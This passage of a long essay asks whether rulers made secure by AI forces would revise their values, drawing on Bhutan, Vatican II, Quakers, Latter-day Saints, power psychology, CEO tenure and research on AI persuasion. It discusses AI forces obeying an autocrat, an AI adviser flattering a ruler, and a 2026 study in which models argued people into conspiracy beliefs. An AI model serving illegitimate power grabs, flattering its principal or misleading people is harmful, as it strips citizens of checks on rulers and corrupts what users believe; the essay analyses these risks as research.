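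The same king who cared about the country's welfare presided over the expulsion of the Lhotshampa, and he later praised Bhutan's "national homogeneity". Gallenkamp treats the expulsion as the one exception to a record of benevolent rule. But it is hard to dismiss the loss of a seventh of the population as an exception, especially since the king's conviction about what held the nation together helped to cause it. A secure ruler with strong convictions could govern benevolently in other ways and still expel a minority, and no one would be able to stop the expulsion.

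### Personal example and binding rules

Ashoka lived for almost thirty years after Kalinga, and Bhutan's constitution is only 18 years old, so it is too early to say that the king's reform has lasted better than Ashoka's. The king's reform has passed one important test, since voters replaced the governing party in each of the three general elections after 2008 and each government left office peacefully. Nobody has tried to remove a king, so the constitution's rule for doing so is untested.

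Bhutan's reform has a better chance of lasting than Ashoka's had because it gave other people a share of power. Members of parliament would lose their jobs if a future king restored absolute rule, and voters would lose a right they have now used several times. Ashoka's subjects gained wells, medical care and gentler officials, but no means of defending them. Rules are not enough without people who have a stake in keeping them. An earlier rule subjected Bhutan's king to a vote of confidence, but the assembly gave it up within a few years.

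Bhutan's fourth king also left office while he was healthy, so he could help his son through the first years of the new system. Ashoka kept power until he died, and his successors inherited all of it.

Bhutan's arrangement still depends on human soldiers. A king who wanted to dissolve parliament illegally would have to persuade the army to help him. If AI forces replaced the soldiers and obeyed the king as their commander, he could do it alone. If they obeyed the constitution instead, the fourth king's reform would be harder to undo than any of Ashoka's edicts.

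## The Second Vatican Council: a secure institution that reformed itself

Ashoka and Bhutan's fourth king were individual rulers acting on their own convictions. The Roman Catholic Church is a harder test, because much of its structure exists to keep it from changing its positions. No one can remove a pope, and popes appoint the cardinals who elect their successors. The Church holds that its settled doctrine is permanently true, and in 1870 the First Vatican Council declared that popes cannot err when they formally define a doctrine.

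At the Second Vatican Council (1962–65), the world's Catholic bishops changed what the Church taught and how it worshipped, though no revolt, conquest or bankruptcy had forced them to. The Church had long approved of Catholic governments restricting other religions, on the principle that error has no rights, but the council declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom. It rejected the idea that Jews as a people were guilty of the death of Jesus, wrote respectfully of Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism, and opened the way for Mass in everyday languages instead of Latin.

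### How the bishops took over the council

John XXIII was 76 when the cardinals elected him in October 1958, and many of them expected a short, quiet reign. On 25 January 1959 he told eighteen cardinals that he would call a council. They responded with silence, which pained him, as Gaillardetz (2014) recounts in *Why Vatican II Didn't Fail*.

Pope John let the Curia, the Church's central administration, prepare the council. Its officials asked 2,812 bishops, theologians and others for suggestions and received 2,150 replies. They sorted these under the headings of church law and textbook theology, and many of the newer ideas got lost. By early 1962 the preparatory commissions had written more than 70 drafts, most of which defended existing doctrine. Nobody could remove John from office, but when the Belgian cardinal Leo Suenens asked him why he had put the heads of the Curia's departments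 in charge, he laughed and said he hadn't had the courage to do otherwise.

*How Culture Mattered at Vatican II* (Wilde, 2004) draws on interviews with 80 of the council's leaders. Even powerful bishops among them had expected to rubber-stamp the Curia's views. On 13 October 1962, officials handed out lists of the men who had served on the preparatory commissions, clearly hoping the bishops would re-elect them. But Cardinal Liénart of Lille asked for time to nominate others. The bishops applauded, and the session ended after fifteen minutes.

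The decisive fight came in November, over a draft on the sources of revelation, meaning how God's word reaches believers. Cardinal Alfredo Ottaviani, who ran the department that policed doctrine (the Holy Office), defended the draft. The draft treated scripture and church tradition as two separate sources. Critics replied that there was one source, the word of God, which reached people through both. They also thought the draft would offend Protestants and hamper biblical scholars. In the speech introducing the draft, its defenders held that a council's doctrinal statements, "even if perfectible, are irreformable" (quoted in Komonchak, 2012, *The Conciliar Discussion on the Sources of Revelation*).

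On 20 November the bishops voted on whether to stop discussing the draft. There were 1,368 votes to stop and 822 to continue, with 19 invalid votes. Stopping required two-thirds, or 1,473 votes, so the discussion continued although 62% had voted to end it. Komonchak points out that the wording of the question decided the result, because if officials had asked whether to continue, just over a third of the bishops could have ended the discussion.

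John had followed the proceedings on closed-circuit television, according to Time's *Pope John XXIII's New Pentecost*. The next day he sent the draft to a new commission, which Ottaviani led jointly with Cardinal Augustin Bea, who ran the office for relations with other Christians. The rewritten text passed in 1965 by 2,344 votes to 6. AI officials enforcing the two-thirds rule would have kept the old draft before the council, unless the pope had the power to overrule them.

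Most bishops had learned their theology decades earlier, and during the council they studied it again. Some of their teachers had recently been in trouble with Rome. O'Malley (2012), in *The Hermeneutic of Reform*, describes how the Holy Office stopped the French theologian Yves Congar from reprinting or translating his 1950 book on church reform and made him submit later work to a censor. The American Jesuit John Courtney Murray stopped publishing on religious freedom in 1955 on his superiors' instructions, but later became a main author of the council's declaration on it. Ottaviani asked John to send another theologian, Karl Rahner, away from Rome. John asked who was inviting such people to lecture, and when he heard that the bishops were, he refused to interfere.

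John died in June 1963, and his more cautious successor, Paul VI, continued the council. The bishops approved *Nostra Aetate*, on Jews and other faiths, by 2,221 votes to 88 in October 1965, and *Dignitatis Humanae*, on religious freedom, by 2,308 to 70 that December. The bishops were more divided than these margins suggest, because opponents tended to vote for the final texts. In September 1965, 224 had voted against using the religious freedom draft as the basis for a final text.

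### How to change a doctrine that cannot change

The council could not simply announce that earlier popes had been wrong. O'Malley describes three ways Catholics could justify change without calling it change. They could update practices to suit the times. They could use John Henry Newman's theory of 1845 to argue that a doctrine had developed, as an acorn grows into an oak. Or they could use ancient sources to correct more recent habits.

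The declaration on religious freedom combined all three. Its drafters began with the old, undisputed teaching that no one may force another person to believe. They joined it to the equally old duty to follow one's conscience, and concluded that a state also violates religious freedom when it bans a minority's worship. They could then treat nineteenth-century popes' condemnations of religious liberty as responses to the anticlerical governments of that time. In the text, the bishops claim to be developing the teaching of recent popes.

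O'Malley argues that the declaration in fact replaced one system with another. The old system was an alliance of church and state that went back in some form to Constantine, and the Vatican's agreement with Franco still embodied it just before the council. He also stresses that development and a return to the sources work differently. A theory of development tends to justify whatever the Church has become, whereas old sources can show that it went wrong. The reformers seem to have needed both, since the sources gave them new content and the idea of development reassured bishops that they were not breaking with the past.

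Traditionalists called the declaration a contradiction, and they had a good case on the narrow question of what earlier popes had taught about the state. The reinterpretation succeeded because the living bishops and pope had the authority to accept it. If the Church had instead consulted an AI model of Pius IX, who in 1864 condemned the claim that people may freely choose their religion, the model would surely have rejected Murray's argument.

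The Church's highest goals, such as saving souls, did not change. But its new view of coercion seems to have been more than a tactic. Catholics had long demanded religious freedom where they were a minority while refusing it to others where they were the majority. After 1965 the Church accepted religious freedom even in countries where it lost by doing so, and Franco's government passed a law on religious freedom in 1967 to bring Spain into line with the Church's new position.

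### What moved the bishops

Part of the answer is organisation. The main progressive group had 22 members, who met weekly and reported to their national bishops' conferences. Wilde estimates that they could reach about 1,800 bishops within a week and learn what those bishops would accept. The main conservative group had 10 to 16 members. Its members believed that authority belonged to the pope and distrusted bishops who acted together, so they avoided the conferences that could have brought them votes. The progressives won the first vote on a document about the Virgin Mary by only 40 votes. By the final vote, two-thirds of those who had sided with the conservatives had switched.

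The reformers won because they were well organised, but that doesn't explain why they wanted reform. Wilde's book *Vatican II* (2007) also attributes the reforms to a concern for legitimacy, and describes the declaration on religious freedom as "ceding power, gaining legitimacy". According to Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, Wilde obtained individual bishops' votes from the Vatican archive and sorted their countries into four groups. Bishops from countries with many Protestants, such as Germany and the United States, wanted better relations with other Christians. They allied with Latin American bishops, who cared more about poverty, and with bishops from mission territories in Africa and Asia. The fourth group was Italy and Spain, where the Church had a near-monopoly.

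Wilde, Geraty and colleagues (2010), in *Religious Economy or Organizational Field?*, used these records to analyse two contentious votes, one on the sources of revelation and the first on Mary. Where the Church had a stable monopoly as the state religion, its leaders were almost impervious to outside influence and opposed most kinds of change, according to the summary in Legally Sociable's *Sociologist peeks behind the curtain of Vatican II*. This is discouraging for the hope that security frees rulers to reform, because the most secure bishops were the least interested in reform, and the push for it came from bishops who lived beside rivals and needed their respect. But bishops in state churches also had the most privileges to lose, so security may not be the only reason they opposed change.

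A review in Commonweal accepts Wilde's findings on organisation but faults her theology and her neglect of context, in particular that John XXIII put Christian unity on the agenda. Wilde herself calls the popes necessary but not sufficient. Pius XII had considered a council around 1950, let officials work on it in secret, then dropped the idea. The Church faced much the same world in 1959, so the change of pope mattered, as a change of leader often does in autocracies.

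#### In what sense was the Church secure?

Before the council, the pope's office was safe, and so were the bishops' posts in most countries. Catholic numbers were growing and American seminaries were full. The steep fall in vocations in the West came mostly after the council, so it cannot have caused the council. But French and German bishops had worried for years about workers who no longer came to Mass, which probably made them more open to change.

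Communism was a direct threat in Eastern Europe, where governments kept many bishops from attending. Both sides at the council could cite this threat in support of their position. Conservatives wanted the council to condemn communism, while some Polish bishops welcomed a declaration on religious freedom because they could use it against their own government.

The Church was much less secure in its hold over believers. It had no army and, in most countries, no police to enforce its teaching, so people could leave. Its reputation therefore mattered in a way that a ruler's would not if AI forces controlled the borders and the streets. Paul VI had the bishops vote on the religious freedom draft in September 1965, shortly before he addressed the United Nations.

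The new teaching on Jews is the best evidence that self-interest was not the reformers' only motive. In 1926 a group of priests in Rome asked the Church to drop the word "perfidious" from its Good Friday prayer for the Jews. The group soon included 19 cardinals and more than 300 bishops, but the Holy Office dissolved it in 1928. In 1959 John removed the word on his own authority. He had helped Jewish refugees as a diplomat in Istanbul during the war. In 1960 he met Jules Isaac, a French historian whose wife and daughter the Nazis had murdered, and then asked Bea's office to prepare a text on the Jews.

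O'Malley notes that Benedict XVI, who had attended the council as a young theologian, later named the Nazis' crimes as a reason the Church had to redefine its relationship with Judaism. Jews had little power to punish the Church if it did nothing, but Arab governments objected to the text, and bishops from the Middle East feared for their own communities. So the bishops seem to have acted largely from conscience, with some concern for the Church's good name. But a request that 19 cardinals had made without success before the Holocaust was granted after it. If secure rulers learn only from disasters of that size, the fact that they can learn is not very reassuring.

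### What the popes would not change

John created a small commission on birth control in 1963, and Paul VI enlarged it. Paul also took birth control and priestly celibacy off the council's agenda. In 1966 the commission's bishops voted 9 to 3, with 3 abstentions, that contraception was not wrong in itself, and most of its theologians agreed. In July 1968 Paul rejected their advice in the encyclical *Humanae Vitae* and kept the ban.

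Wilde thinks progressives at the council avoided a hard fight over birth control because Protestants, whose opinion they cared about, were not pressing them on it. The Commonweal reviewer replies that such a fight would have meant confronting Paul directly, which no bishop would do. The reviewer's explanation seems stronger, given that Paul had already closed the subject. The commission's minority also had an argument that defenders of the old church–state system lacked. Pius XI had condemned contraception in 1930, a few months after Anglican bishops accepted it in some cases. The minority argued that reversing him would mean admitting that the Holy Spirit had guided the Anglicans and not the pope. Reinterpretation works best when the founding texts support it, but early Christian writers had condemned contraception too, so reformers could not easily appeal to an older, more lenient tradition.

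Many Catholic couples simply ignored the ruling. Under AI enforcement they might not have had that choice.

The council's changes to doctrine have lasted better than its attempts to share power. Gaillardetz notes that the bishops had described the Curia as serving them as well as the pope, but that the new code of church law left out the reference to serving the bishops. The Vatican also kept tight control of later meetings of bishops. Progressives had let down their guard towards the end of the council and did little to organise against a conservative revival, writes Coleman, in *Vatican II*, a review of Wilde's book. Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre, a leader of the conservative group, rejected the declaration on religious freedom and in 1988 consecrated four bishops without permission, which led to his excommunication. Catholics still argue over whether the council continued the Church's tradition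 or broke with it, as Sweeney (2024) describes in *How Should We Remember Vatican II?*

### From Francis to Leo XIV

In August 2018 Pope Francis changed the Catechism, the official summary of Catholic teaching, to call the death penalty "inadmissible" in all cases. Earlier popes had allowed it and carried out executions in their own territories. The Vatican again said the change developed earlier teaching without contradicting it, and again some theologians disagreed. No one had threatened the Church over the issue, so this looks like reform from conviction. It also required little sacrifice, since Vatican City had abolished its own death penalty in 1969.

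The Church has been slower to share power. From 2021 to 2024 Francis ran the synodal process, a worldwide consultation on how the Church should make decisions. In October 2023 women voted for the first time in an assembly of the Synod of Bishops, but the assembly only advised the pope, and it left open whether women could become deacons, the lowest rank of ordained clergy. When Francis allowed priests to give informal blessings to same-sex couples in December 2023, bishops across most of Africa declined to allow them.

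Francis died in April 2025. He had appointed 108 of the 133 cardinals who elected Leo XIV in May, so a system built to preserve orthodoxy may now help preserve his reforms. Leo has kept the synodal process going, with an assembly planned for 2028, and in January 2026 he began a series of weekly talks on the council's documents. But in an interview published in September 2025, he said a change in teaching on sexuality or marriage was highly unlikely in the near future. That December, a Vatican commission advised against ordaining women as deacons but did not rule it out permanently.

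### Quakers and Latter-day Saints

When the Quakers of Pennsylvania renounced slaveholding, they gave up something more valuable than the Church did in 2018. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown sent their local meeting a protest against slavery, and the higher meetings declined to act on it. Many leading Quakers owned slaves. Benjamin Lay, one of the fiercest Quaker critics of slavery, wrote a book against it, and in 1738 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, the movement's regional governing body, published a notice repudiating him and the book. His local meeting disowned him. In 1758 the Yearly Meeting barred members who bought or sold slaves from taking part in its business, and sent John Woolman and others to reason with slaveholders in their homes. In 1776 it decided to expel members who refused to free the people they held.

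No government demanded this, and slavery was legal and profitable. But the Quakers were under other pressure. War on the frontier in the 1750s had made it hard for pacifists to govern Pennsylvania, and many Quakers saw the fighting as God's punishment for their worldliness. Fewer of the meeting's leaders owned slaves by then, so the change came partly from new leaders and only partly from persuasion. It still took 88 years, and critics of slavery were able to keep arguing because nobody could silence them.

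The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints opened its priesthood to all worthy men in June 1978, having barred Black men since the mid-nineteenth century. Protesters had targeted its university's sports teams around 1970, but the worst of that pressure had passed. A more immediate problem was Brazil, where the church was about to open a temple and could not reliably tell which members had African ancestry. The ban also seems to have deeply troubled the church's president, Spencer Kimball. He spent months praying and consulting the other senior leaders, because he wanted them to be unanimous. An attempt to lift the ban in 1969 had failed because the leaders at the time were not.

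Latter-day Saints believe that their president can receive new revelation, so Kimball did not need to reinterpret old texts. Bruce McConkie, a senior leader who had defended the ban, told members to forget whatever he and earlier leaders had said against the new policy. A rule that lets current leaders overrule earlier ones makes reform much easier, but it would make a return to the old policy just as easy if a later president sincerely believed that God wanted one.

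## Experiments on power and open-mindedness

Kings, popes and party leaders differ in too many ways for history alone to show how power affects open-mindedness. Psychologists can test this more directly by giving people power at random, although the participants are usually students and hold power for only a few minutes. A few researchers have also compared secure power with power that someone might take away. This comparison matters because protection by AI might make rulers more open-minded if the fear of losing power is what closes their minds, but not if power itself does.

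### What power does in the laboratory

In 2003 the psychologist Dacher Keltner and colleagues proposed that power makes people pursue rewards and act freely, while powerlessness makes them watch for threats and hold back. Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025), in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, tested this idea on 813 samples with 269,534 participants and found good support for it. Power increased boldness more than it reduced caution, and it worked more through emotions than thinking. In Arizona State University's *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), Tyler Sabey compares power to caffeine, saying it strengthens what is already in a person. Powerful people are more likely to help others and speak up, but also more likely to be aggressive and act rashly.

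On this account, power would make a ruler who already wants reform bolder about it, but would not make other rulers want it.

Feeling powerful and holding a powerful position can have different effects. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, pooled 245 samples and found that the feeling explained behaviour better than the position did. A high position made people bolder by making them feel powerful, but it also directly made them more inhibited. One possible reason is that real positions come with duties and scrutiny. A ruler with AI forces would feel powerful but face much less scrutiny.

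Pooling hundreds of studies does not help much if journals mostly published the striking results, and other researchers have repeated one of the best-known experiments in this field without getting the same result. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported from that experiment that power makes people worse at taking another person's perspective. They asked some students to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. The students then drew a capital E on their foreheads. In the high-power group, 33% drew it so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to others, compared with 12% in the low-power group.

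In a second experiment, 42 students read about a colleague who had a bad meal at a restaurant and then emailed the friend who had recommended it, calling it "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend could not tell. Students who had written about having power were more likely to assume that the friend would recognize the sarcasm. The gap between the groups was 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for psychology.

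Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the restaurant experiment with 2,969 people, most of them students at 20 sites in the United States and Canada. They found a gap of 0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.10). They would have been very unlikely to miss an effect of the original size with a sample that large. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, ran the forehead test in person and online and found no clear effect overall.

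Claims that power affects kindness look weak too. FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a 2025 attempt to repeat an experiment on concern for others. The replication found no significant difference between 136 people in a powerful condition and 129 in a powerless one. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), a meta-analysis of helpful behaviour, reports estimates close to zero.

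Perhaps power does not make people self-centred, or perhaps writing a few sentences about an old memory barely makes anyone feel powerful. Either way, the 2006 results are very weak evidence about rulers.

### Hearing an argument while powerful

In a 2007 study, Pablo Briñol, Richard Petty and colleagues found that the effect of power on persuasion depended on timing. Ohio State University's *When People Feel Powerful, They Ignore New Opinions, Study Finds* (2008) describes how pairs of students role-played a boss and an employee taking orders, then saw an advertisement for a mobile phone. Half read strong arguments, such as a battery that recharged in five minutes, and half read weak ones, such as a broad currency converter. The employees liked the phone much more when the arguments were strong. The bosses rated it about the same either way, which suggests that they were not paying attention.

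Other students read the advertisement and wrote down their thoughts before playing boss or employee. This time the quality of the arguments affected the bosses more than the employees. The researchers suggest that power makes people confident in whatever they are already thinking. People given power before they hear an argument trust their old opinion and see no need to listen, while people given power after hearing a good argument trust the new thoughts it prompted.

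These experiments come from the same period as the restaurant study and also used students, so they deserve some caution. If the explanation is right, rulers who have been secure for a long time would probably be harder to persuade, because they hear every argument while already feeling powerful. The explanation also fits Gorbachev, who began to doubt the Soviet system on trips abroad as a provincial official and acted on those doubts once he ruled.

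However, *Power and Persuasion* (2017), a review of this research, cites evidence that powerful people think harder about a message when they focus on their responsibilities or need the information for a goal. A secure ruler answers to nobody, so any sense of responsibility would have to come from the ruler.

### Ignoring advice

Researchers measure advice-taking by asking people for an estimate, showing them someone else's, and letting them revise. The weight of advice is how far they move toward the other estimate, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who first guesses 100, sees 200 and settles on 130 has a weight of advice of 0.3.

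Most people give advice too little weight, and powerful people seem to give it even less. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) surveyed 208 people who were about to start business degrees. The participants rated their own power and confidence, and their co-workers rated how well they took advice. Those who rated themselves as more powerful took less advice, partly because they were more confident in their own judgment. In two later experiments, the researchers manipulated power and found the same result. In the second, the powerful participants' final estimates were also less accurate.

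A little algebra shows how much accuracy a person can lose by ignoring advice. Suppose that two people's estimates have independent errors that average zero, with the same variance σ². If the first person gives the second's estimate a weight of w, the final error has a variance of σ²[(1 − w)² + w²]. Equal weights cut the variance by half. A weight of 0.3 cuts it by 42%, and a weight of 0.1 by only 18%.

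People who feel powerful seem to discount even expert advice. In *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012), 107 students first guessed people's weights from photographs, earning a dollar for each guess within ten pounds. Later experiments varied the adviser's expertise. Participants with little or ordinary power gave experts more weight than novices, but those who felt powerful discounted both equally. The powerful participants seemed to treat experts as rivals. When they were led to feel cooperative towards their advisers, they gave experts more weight than novices.

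Harvard later found that Francesca Gino, one of the three researchers, had committed misconduct in other papers, and revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies the charge, but the finding is a reason to rely more on See and colleagues.

### Secure and threatened power

Most experiments on power don't clearly separate a person's ability to influence others from other people's ability to influence that person. *Actor and partner power are distinct and have differential effects* makes this distinction. Researchers often create "low power" by giving someone else control over the participant, so a difference between the high-power and low-power groups may come from the effects of dependence on the powerless. The distinction matters for secure rulers because AI enforcement would give a ruler more power over others and leave others with almost no power over the ruler.

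Jon Maner and Nicole Mead came closer to testing security in five experiments published in 2010. They made students leaders of small groups and told some of them that they might lose the position. Most leaders served the group well. But those who had a strong desire for dominance and thought their position was unstable kept useful information from the group, excluded a highly skilled member, and stopped a capable one from having any influence. Leaders who wanted dominance just as much but felt safe did not do this.

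This result is probably the most hopeful one for anyone who thinks secure rulers would behave better, because people who win absolute power are likely to want dominance. It also resembles events in several autocracies. Mao purged able colleagues, and Mohammed bin Salman detained princes who might have replaced him. A ruler whom nobody could replace would have less reason to do either.

Security also seems to make powerful people more careful. In 2011 Jennifer Jordan, Niro Sivanathan and Galinsky reported four studies in which powerful people with unstable positions took more risks than those with stable ones. The tasks included blackjack and a game of pumping up a balloon without bursting it. Stress seemed to explain the difference. A calmer ruler would be less likely to start a reckless war like the one the Saudi crown prince started in Yemen. But giving up power is also risky, and a ruler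 comfortable with the present order has little reason to do it.

Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen studied a different kind of threat in 2009. Across four studies, in workplaces and in the laboratory, powerful people became more aggressive only when they felt incompetent. Boosting their self-worth removed the aggression.

A king protected by AI forces might still feel less competent than any king before him if his AI systems plan, write and argue better than he does. See and colleagues cite evidence that managers who fear losing power resist decision aids. A secure ruler would have less of that fear, but might still dislike being less able than his AI systems.

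There is also evidence that power does harm even when leaders have no position to defend. In a 2015 study by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, participants played games for real money in which leaders could divide the payouts as they liked. Leaders could take more for themselves by reducing the group's total earnings, and those with more followers, or more ways to enforce their will, did this more often. More honest leaders behaved better at first, but over time power affected them too.

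So insecurity causes some of the harm, especially in people who crave dominance, but temptation causes some of it too. These experiments support the claim that security removes one motive for treating able subordinates badly, which is narrower than some writers' claim that secure power improves people. They did not test whether secure people become more willing to revise their values.

### From ten minutes to thirty years

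A student who plays the boss in an experiment knows that the game will end within the hour. Unlike some long-serving rulers, the student has not had decades of flattery and has no crimes to justify. Over a long rule, the effects of power might fade as the ruler gets used to it, or build up as advisers learn what the ruler likes to hear. No ethical experiment could settle this. The nearest substitute is research on chief executives, who hold real power for years and leave good records.

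In 1991 Donald Hambrick and Gregory Fukutomi proposed that a chief executive's time in office has five seasons. New executives first carry out the task the board gave them, then experiment, then settle on a theme, then make only small adjustments, and finally harm the company's performance. Over the years they grow more committed to their own formula, lose interest in the job, and hear from fewer sources, while their power keeps rising. AI could widen a ruler's sources of information, but it would do less to reduce boredom or commitment to a formula.

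The same year, Danny Miller found in *Stale in the Saddle* that companies with long-serving chief executives were less well suited to their markets. Later work shows that much depends on how fast the industry changes. In 2006 Andrew Henderson, Miller and Hambrick compared 98 chief executives of food companies with 228 in the computer industry. In food, where little changed, performance improved for the first 10 to 15 years and declined only among the few who stayed longer. In computers, performance was best when chief executives started and declined steadily after that.

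These figures may understate the problem, because boards dismiss executives who fail early, leaving better-than-average ones in office. But an executive who stays in office without new ideas has not necessarily refused any. A board that wants a new strategy usually hires a new chief executive, so the old one rarely gets the chance to show a change of mind.

The political evidence concerns actual rulers, but it is hard to separate the effects of holding power from traits the rulers already had. Elias Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden found in 2015 that economies tended to do worse the longer a ruler had been in office, most clearly in Africa and the Near East. But Treisman attributes the rigidity of long-serving dictators mostly to selection, so a ruler who seems closed-minded after thirty years in office may have been that way when he took power.

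Justices of the US Supreme Court are a useful comparison because they have great power and, in practice, keep it for life. In 2007 Lee Epstein and colleagues studied the voting records of justices since the 1930s and found that almost all had drifted left or right, some more than once. Harry Blackmun voted to uphold the death penalty in the 1970s but announced in 1994, aged 85, that he would no longer support it.

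This is good evidence that secure, elderly people with power can change their minds about moral questions. But a justice has to hear both sides of every case, publish reasons, and read the dissents of colleagues who cannot be fired. A dictator could choose to work this way, but few have.

### Who gets the job

Most students in these experiments would never become dictators, and the people who do may respond to power differently. In 2020 Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros compared expert ratings of more than 150 political leaders, including 14 autocrats. The experts rated the autocrats as less agreeable and less emotionally stable than the other leaders, and as more narcissistic, psychopathic and manipulative. But the experts already knew how these leaders had governed, so their ratings of personality are partly ratings of that conduct.

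The pattern is much weaker in ordinary workplaces. A 2019 meta-analysis by Karen Landay and colleagues found that psychopathic traits gave people only a slight advantage in becoming leaders. In 2020 Cameron Anderson and colleagues followed up people whose personalities they had measured about 14 years earlier, and found that selfish and combative people had gained no more power at work than anyone else. Their poor relationships roughly offset the advantage they got from being aggressive.

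That balance depends on contenders needing other people. Ruthlessness probably helps more in seizing an autocracy than it does in an office, and a contender who could rely on AI systems would need even fewer allies. If power mostly amplifies existing traits, as Sabey suggests, then a ruler's initial character matters more than how security later changes it.

### Do adults change their basic attitudes?

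Rulers may also be slow to change because most adults are. In 2020 the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey examined 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which had interviewed the same Americans three times at two-year intervals. People often gave different answers from one interview to the next, and Kiley and Vaisey wanted to know whether these people had changed their minds or their answers were varying around a fixed opinion.

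Their test predicts the third answer from the first two:

y₃ = a + b₁y₁ + b₂y₂

If people have settled opinions and their answers only fluctuate around them, the first answer is as good a guide as the second, so b₁ and b₂ should be equal. If people update and the change lasts, the second answer contains information that the first does not, so b₂ should be larger. For most questions, the results were closer to the settled pattern. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues.

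If adults rarely change their minds, societies must change mainly as younger generations with different views replace older ones. Some cases don't fit this theory. For example, Dawn Baunach found in 2012 that about two-thirds of the growth in American support for same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2010 came from people changing their minds, and about a third from generational replacement.

In a 2023 reply, Philipp Lersch argued that four years is too short to catch slow change. Lersch used six panels from five countries, some of which had followed people for decades, and found lasting change in adulthood on many measures, often after events such as having a child or losing a job. Both results can be right, because basic attitudes seem to change little over a few years but shift over a lifetime. Those shifts seem to come mostly from events that alter how a person lives, and a secure ruler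 would experience few of them.

Whether a ruler who does not die will ever change depends on what happens over far longer periods than anyone has studied. Suppose that 5% of people make a lasting change on some basic question in any four years. If every ruler has that same chance in each four-year period, about 92% will have changed within 200 years. If instead half of rulers have a 10% chance in each period and the other half never change, the initial four-year figure is still 5%, but no more than half will ever change. A four-year survey cannot distinguish these two cases. Neither calculation shows whether the change would be for the better.

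It is also unclear why younger people change more. If it is because ageing brains become less flexible, a treatment that stopped ageing might keep a ruler's mind open. But if it is because people accumulate commitments, friends and past decisions to defend, the treatment would make rulers less open-minded by giving them more time to accumulate these. The research on chief executives points towards the second explanation, since many of them become less open to change within 15 years on the job, well before old age.

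While the ruler stayed the same, younger generations of subjects would keep forming new views, and the gap between ruler and ruled could widen for centuries. In the past, such gaps helped bring down rulers or led their heirs to change course. If medicine ended ageing for everyone, there would be fewer new generations, and the subjects' views would also change more slowly.

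## AI advisers and whether they could change a ruler's values

Conversation might still change a secure ruler's mind, even though events would do little to change it. An AI adviser could be available at any hour, draw on more knowledge than any minister, and have no career to protect.

### Why rulers hear so little bad news

Subordinates tend to tell rulers what they want to hear, because people who bring bad news can be fired or worse. Repression also hides what the public thinks, which the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the "dictator's dilemma". Gammon argued that this happens in China.

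A farming scandal under Khrushchev shows how this works. He wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with America in meat production. On 30 December 1958 the party in Ryazan, a region south-east of Moscow, pledged 75,000 tons for the coming year, about 50% more than its quota. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) describes how an official came from Moscow three days later with a request, supposedly from Khrushchev, to double the pledge to 150,000. The regional party leader, Aleksei Larionov, agreed.

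By October 1959 Ryazan did not have the cattle. Larionov called in the district party secretaries and asked them one by one whether they would meet their targets. He had worked on two of them beforehand, and once those two said yes, so did the others. Nobody asked how they would do it. When a finance official mentioned deception, Larionov threatened to throw him out of the window. In December the region announced that it had produced 150,000 tons, but the real figure was about 60,000. Larionov killed himself the next September, just before his dismissal, and Brezhnev brought up the affair when he and his colleagues removed Khrushchev in 1964.

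Gorlizki doubts that fear alone explains a fraud of this size. Officials in Kirov, a region similar to Ryazan with an equally overbearing leader, cheated much less. Ryazan's officials had worked together for a decade or more and trusted one another to keep quiet. AI officials counting cattle would not have these long-standing ties. But Ryazan's first pledge was fairly modest, and the impossible figure came from Moscow. Khrushchev would have had to want the truth before an AI adviser could have told him, in January 1959, that the cattle did not exist.

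An AI adviser could have done four different things for Khrushchev:

- **Correct his facts**, by counting the cattle.
- **Expose an inconsistency**, by pointing out that he had denounced Stalin's methods while his favourite regional leader was seizing cows from villagers.
- **Argue for new ends**, for example that feeding people mattered more than beating America.
- **Flatter him**, by praising the plan.

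Better facts mostly change a ruler's methods rather than their goals. Truong Chinh's economists gave him better facts about Vietnam's planned economy, but he still kept the party's monopoly on power. Showing a ruler that their commitments conflict can change their goals, because they have to give something up, but they choose what to give up. Khrushchev, for example, might have resolved such a conflict by deciding that a little Stalinism was acceptable.

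### What a conversation with AI can change

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary people who talked to a chatbot for about ten minutes. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of messages, responding to each person's evidence. A control group talked to the model about something else. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 in another. The effect had not faded when the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again two months later.

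The journal later warned readers about errors in participant screening and in the public dataset, as Retraction Watch reported in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses of that data cover 2,044 people and still show belief falling by about 20%, so the finding seems sound.

This is good evidence that AI can correct factual beliefs, even among people with a reputation for ignoring facts. It worked less well on people who called the theory extremely important to how they saw the world, whose belief fell by only about 6 points in the original analysis. A ruler's beliefs about why he deserves to rule are probably just as important to how he sees the world.

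AI can also mislead. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that 3,996 Americans were unsure about. Belief rose or fell substantially depending on the side the model took, and people reported more trust in AI after it had argued for the conspiracy. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them far worse at spreading false beliefs. A ruler could give the same instruction, but feeling well informed would not be a reliable sign that the adviser was following it.

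#### Policy views

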